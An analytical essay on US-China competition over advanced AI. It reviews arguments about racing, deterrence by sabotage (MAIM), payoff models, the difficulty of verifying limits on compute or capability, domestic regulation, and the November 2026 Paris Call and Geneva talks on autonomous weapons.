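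A lead helps with safety only if whoever holds it is willing and able to slow down. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead of China and that making a new system safe would take nine months. The United States could pause for six months before China caught up, and would then have to choose between finishing the safety work and staying ahead. No single company holds the whole six-month lead, so the government would have to make every American laboratory pause together. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

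They also doubt the second half of Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable harm.

The lead may not last long enough to matter, either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Defenders of chip controls can reply that so narrow a gap calls for stricter controls. That argument has some force, but those who make it concede that there is no room for safety work yet.

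### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, proposed a different way to deal with a determined rival. Each great power would threaten to disable any project that was about to produce superintelligence. It would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Governments would gain nothing by rushing if they all expected their projects to be disabled.

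One advantage of MAIM is that it requires neither trust nor a shared view of the danger from AI. A government that feared only its rival's victory would have enough reason to take part. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the idea deserves further study because even a temporary halt would give researchers and governments time to prepare.

They also find serious faults in it. AI companies and governments will protect their most valuable projects better over time, perhaps using AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and the targets would be in countries with nuclear weapons. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed a data centre was training a dangerous system.

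The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the question of when to strike. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government has to strike before the dangerous system exists, based on its own guess about how close the other side is to building it. Both sides therefore need to agree roughly on how much progress would trigger a strike, and each must believe the other would carry it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the most advanced AI keeps changing, so this threshold would have to change too.

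Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the other's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The threat of war is therefore most believable late in a race, when carrying it out would be most dangerous. Earlier, it may mainly encourage states to hide and fortify their projects, which would make each more afraid of what the other was doing.

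### Why winning a race may not bring safety

Supporters of racing assume that AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They could steal its results, which would cost the United States its lead, or attack the project.

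An American project could avoid this problem if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race against them. It could also avoid the problem if they did not know how far the project had got, but so large a project would be difficult to keep secret. Rivals who expected to win themselves would not pose the problem either, but they would expect to win only if the race was close, and then the United States would have no spare time for safety.

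The argument is persuasive about the danger, but it oversimplifies the choice between theft and attack. A rival that could steal only some of the research might keep spying instead of attacking. Governments are also reluctant to start wars over forecasts. Even so, anyone who believes that superintelligence would be decisive has to explain why a rival would do nothing while the other side built it.

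Katzke and Futerman also worry about who would control a successful project. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower domestic opponents, and a race would give control of it to a few officials or executives working in secret. This concern is especially relevant to Aschenbrenner's case, because his main reason for wanting America to win was to protect democracy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage. They argue that it might do so only if the country's AI were many generations ahead, not one or two, and that large leads are hard to keep. They report that AI companies are generally thought to have reached level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a major state. A rival could therefore steal a leading model instead of building its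 own.

They acknowledge that a sudden burst of self-improvement by AI could still open a large gap between countries. But the faster the AI improved, the harder it would be for anyone to control, and a country that lost control of its AI would gain no advantage over its rivals.

Racing also weakens the research meant to make it safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Discovering that a system is dangerous also does little good if competition prevents its developer from stopping. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study, and that these models can do some of the research. This is a reasonable answer for technical problems, but better models will do little to speed up legislation or negotiations with China.

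### When losing control changes the payoffs

The danger of losing control of AI makes winning the race less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a game that begins as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for both racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful.

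These changes reduce the fear component from 2 to 1 and the temptation component from 1 to 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country with these payoffs would still do better by racing unless it were certain that its rival would hold back, in which case it would be indifferent. Their case therefore depends on influencing the rival, and they argue that a country's own restraint, backed by cooperation or deterrence, makes its rival less likely to race.

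Katzke and Futerman put the value of mutual restraint much higher. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. The fear component is still 1, but the temptation component is −8, so a country will hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. The two papers largely agree on the dangers but differ on how much a country would harm itself by racing alone.

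A government that cares about survival may still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, so an imperfect agreement could be enough.

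All of these calculations use the risk as governments perceive it, which may be very different from the real risk. As in the RAND example, both powers may race even if only one doubts the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of concern among researchers and the public, but weaker evidence of concern among the officials who would decide.

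Officials could also believe in the danger and accept it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The warning in *Qiushi* in November 2026 suggests that the Chinese Communist Party takes the danger more seriously than it used to, but it doesn't show how much the party would give up to avoid it.

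Persuading the other government of the danger may therefore be as useful as sending inspectors. This is harder for the country that is ahead, because its warning can look like an attempt to protect its lead. Sakharov expected Soviet leaders to dismiss an American halt on the hydrogen bomb as a trick. A warning is more believable if it comes with evidence that the other side's scientists can test, or if the country giving it slows its own work.

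Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even without an agreement, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The precedent is useful but imperfect, because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Sharing makes most sense for methods that detect dangerous behaviour without improving performance.

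### Several contests and no finish line

Kahl argues that the United States and China are in several separate competitions rather than a single race. They are competing over the most advanced models, over chips and data centres, over whose technology and standards other countries use, and over putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. In his account, the United States could win some of these and China others. He calls the likely result an asymmetric form of bipolarity, in which neither country leads in every area and both have to manage shared risks over a long period.

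If he is right, falling behind in one contest would be a setback but not a catastrophe, and fear would drive the competition much less than Aschenbrenner supposed. Bargaining would also be easier, because even two countries that care about relative gains could trade concessions on chips for concessions on minerals or robots. The trade truce of November 2025 was a modest deal of this kind.

Governments in several contests may also have a different reason for competing in each. An agreement on the largest models would not cover drones, and a government might spend the money it saved on them. Kennedy made a similar shift when he cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft and ordered more missiles.

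The most important objection is that the contests may not stay separate. If the best models could do most scientific and engineering work, the country that had them might catch up quickly in robots, chips and weapons. Since Kahl published his article in January 2026, developers have relied more on AI to build newer models. But factories, power stations and armies still take years to build or change, so a country that led in models would probably gain ground in the other contests more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected.

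### Checking a limit on AI

Katzke and Futerman draw on two studies of why arms control is difficult. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that this is hardest when military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and when the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces.

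AI in general is difficult on both counts. A company can use the same model to answer customers' questions and to plan air strikes, and inspectors who examined a military system closely enough to see what it does would also learn a great deal more. Katzke and Futerman think that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to monitor, because it would need unusually large data centres that satellites could see and nobody would yet depend on the result. They accept that this could change if better methods reduced the computing power required or let developers spread the work over many sites.

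The first of those changes is well under way. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required companies to report models to the government if their training exceeded that figure. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to better algorithms.

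As algorithms improve, compliance with a limit on computing power reveals less about how capable a country's AI is. Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing when the treaty began, and inspectors would still find full compliance.

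To hold capabilities steady, the two governments would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a three-month run needs about 32,000 chips at the original cap and about 1,200 at the lower one. A satellite could help find a data centre with 32,000 chips, but one with 1,200 would be much easier to hide among ordinary commercial buildings.

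Computing power would still be worth monitoring. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A limit on all the chips a laboratory owns would slow its experiments as well as its largest training runs. But the laboratory would use many of those chips to serve customers, and an inspector outside the building could not tell which ones it used for research.

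The alternative is to limit what models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike computing power, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. However, it cannot be measured from space. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

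Evaluators would therefore have to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

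Even friendly inspection faces Coe and Vaynman's problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent research organisation METR, includes the evaluators' main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. METR was the company's guest and came from the same country. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory, or American inspectors in a Chinese one, would meet far more resistance.

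How much verification an agreement needs depends on the motive for breaking it. Katzke and Futerman regard the race as a stag hunt, so they expect rough checks to be enough and a treaty to need hardly any enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious and think an agreement might need both verification, which reveals cheating, and enforcement, which penalizes it. Economic sanctions are the obvious penalty, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see few concrete proposals that are strong enough. Their caution is sensible, because a government can seldom be sure that it is in a stag hunt.

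### Remedies at home

A government that wants to reduce domestic pressure can act without waiting for its rival. Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the fear of losing to China to justify a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules for speed. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, though the measure did not become law. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race.

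Abiri adds that good regulation need not slow innovation, but much of the supporting research concerns environmental rules. A standard for exhaust fumes can lead carmakers to build a better engine, but a rule that makes a laboratory wait until it can monitor a new model is meant to cause delay, so its supporters have to argue that the delay is justified.

Some of the companies have begun to ask for such rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law that applied to every American developer would remove the fear that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one. It might also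 protect the leading companies from new competitors, so lawmakers should not leave the details to the leading companies.

Governments could also separate the people who assess foreign threats from those who benefit when a threat looks large. In 1961, the US Air Force stood to gain from its own high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Claims about Chinese AI deserve similar scrutiny when they come from a firm that would gain if officials believed them.

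Domestic rules do not bind anyone abroad. An American law could slow the competition considerably if domestic pressure is its main cause. But if American officials are also afraid of China, they will probably keep such a law only while China seems safely behind. The evaluators and records that the law created would still be valuable, because two countries that already monitor their own laboratories have much less to build before they can monitor each other's.

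### The Paris Call and the Geneva decision

Two agreements in November 2026 offer some evidence of whether governments will accept limits on AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the first, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text and lists as signatories nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

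Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose the known risks of their models, to build in ways to shut them down, and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also agreed to share warnings of serious incidents. These are useful steps, but no signatory has to stop building anything. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the call contains no shared limits on risk and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

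The Paris Call is therefore very weak evidence about great-power motives. Most of the countries that signed are well behind the United States and China in AI, and countries that are behind usually have more to gain from limits. The fact that the United States and China didn't sign is not strong evidence of zero-sum rivalry either, because fear or domestic pressure could also lead a government to refuse a vague promise. The document is slightly better evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly and both accepted some outside testing, though on terms that leave them considerable discretion.

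At a United Nations arms conference in Geneva that included the major military powers, governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

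This is somewhat stronger evidence than the Paris Call, because the governments that are building autonomous weapons agreed to negotiate about them. But a state gives up little by negotiating, and it can take part in order to delay or weaken the result. Opposition to binding rules is also weak evidence of motive, because software can make a weapon autonomous without changing how it looks, so inspectors would struggle to detect cheating.

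The draft text will be more revealing if it asks governments to give something up. Most of them would give up very little by banning machines that decide to launch nuclear weapons. A ban on weapons that choose human targets without an operator's approval would affect programmes that armed forces are already funding, so a government that accepted it along with inspections would be giving up something significant.
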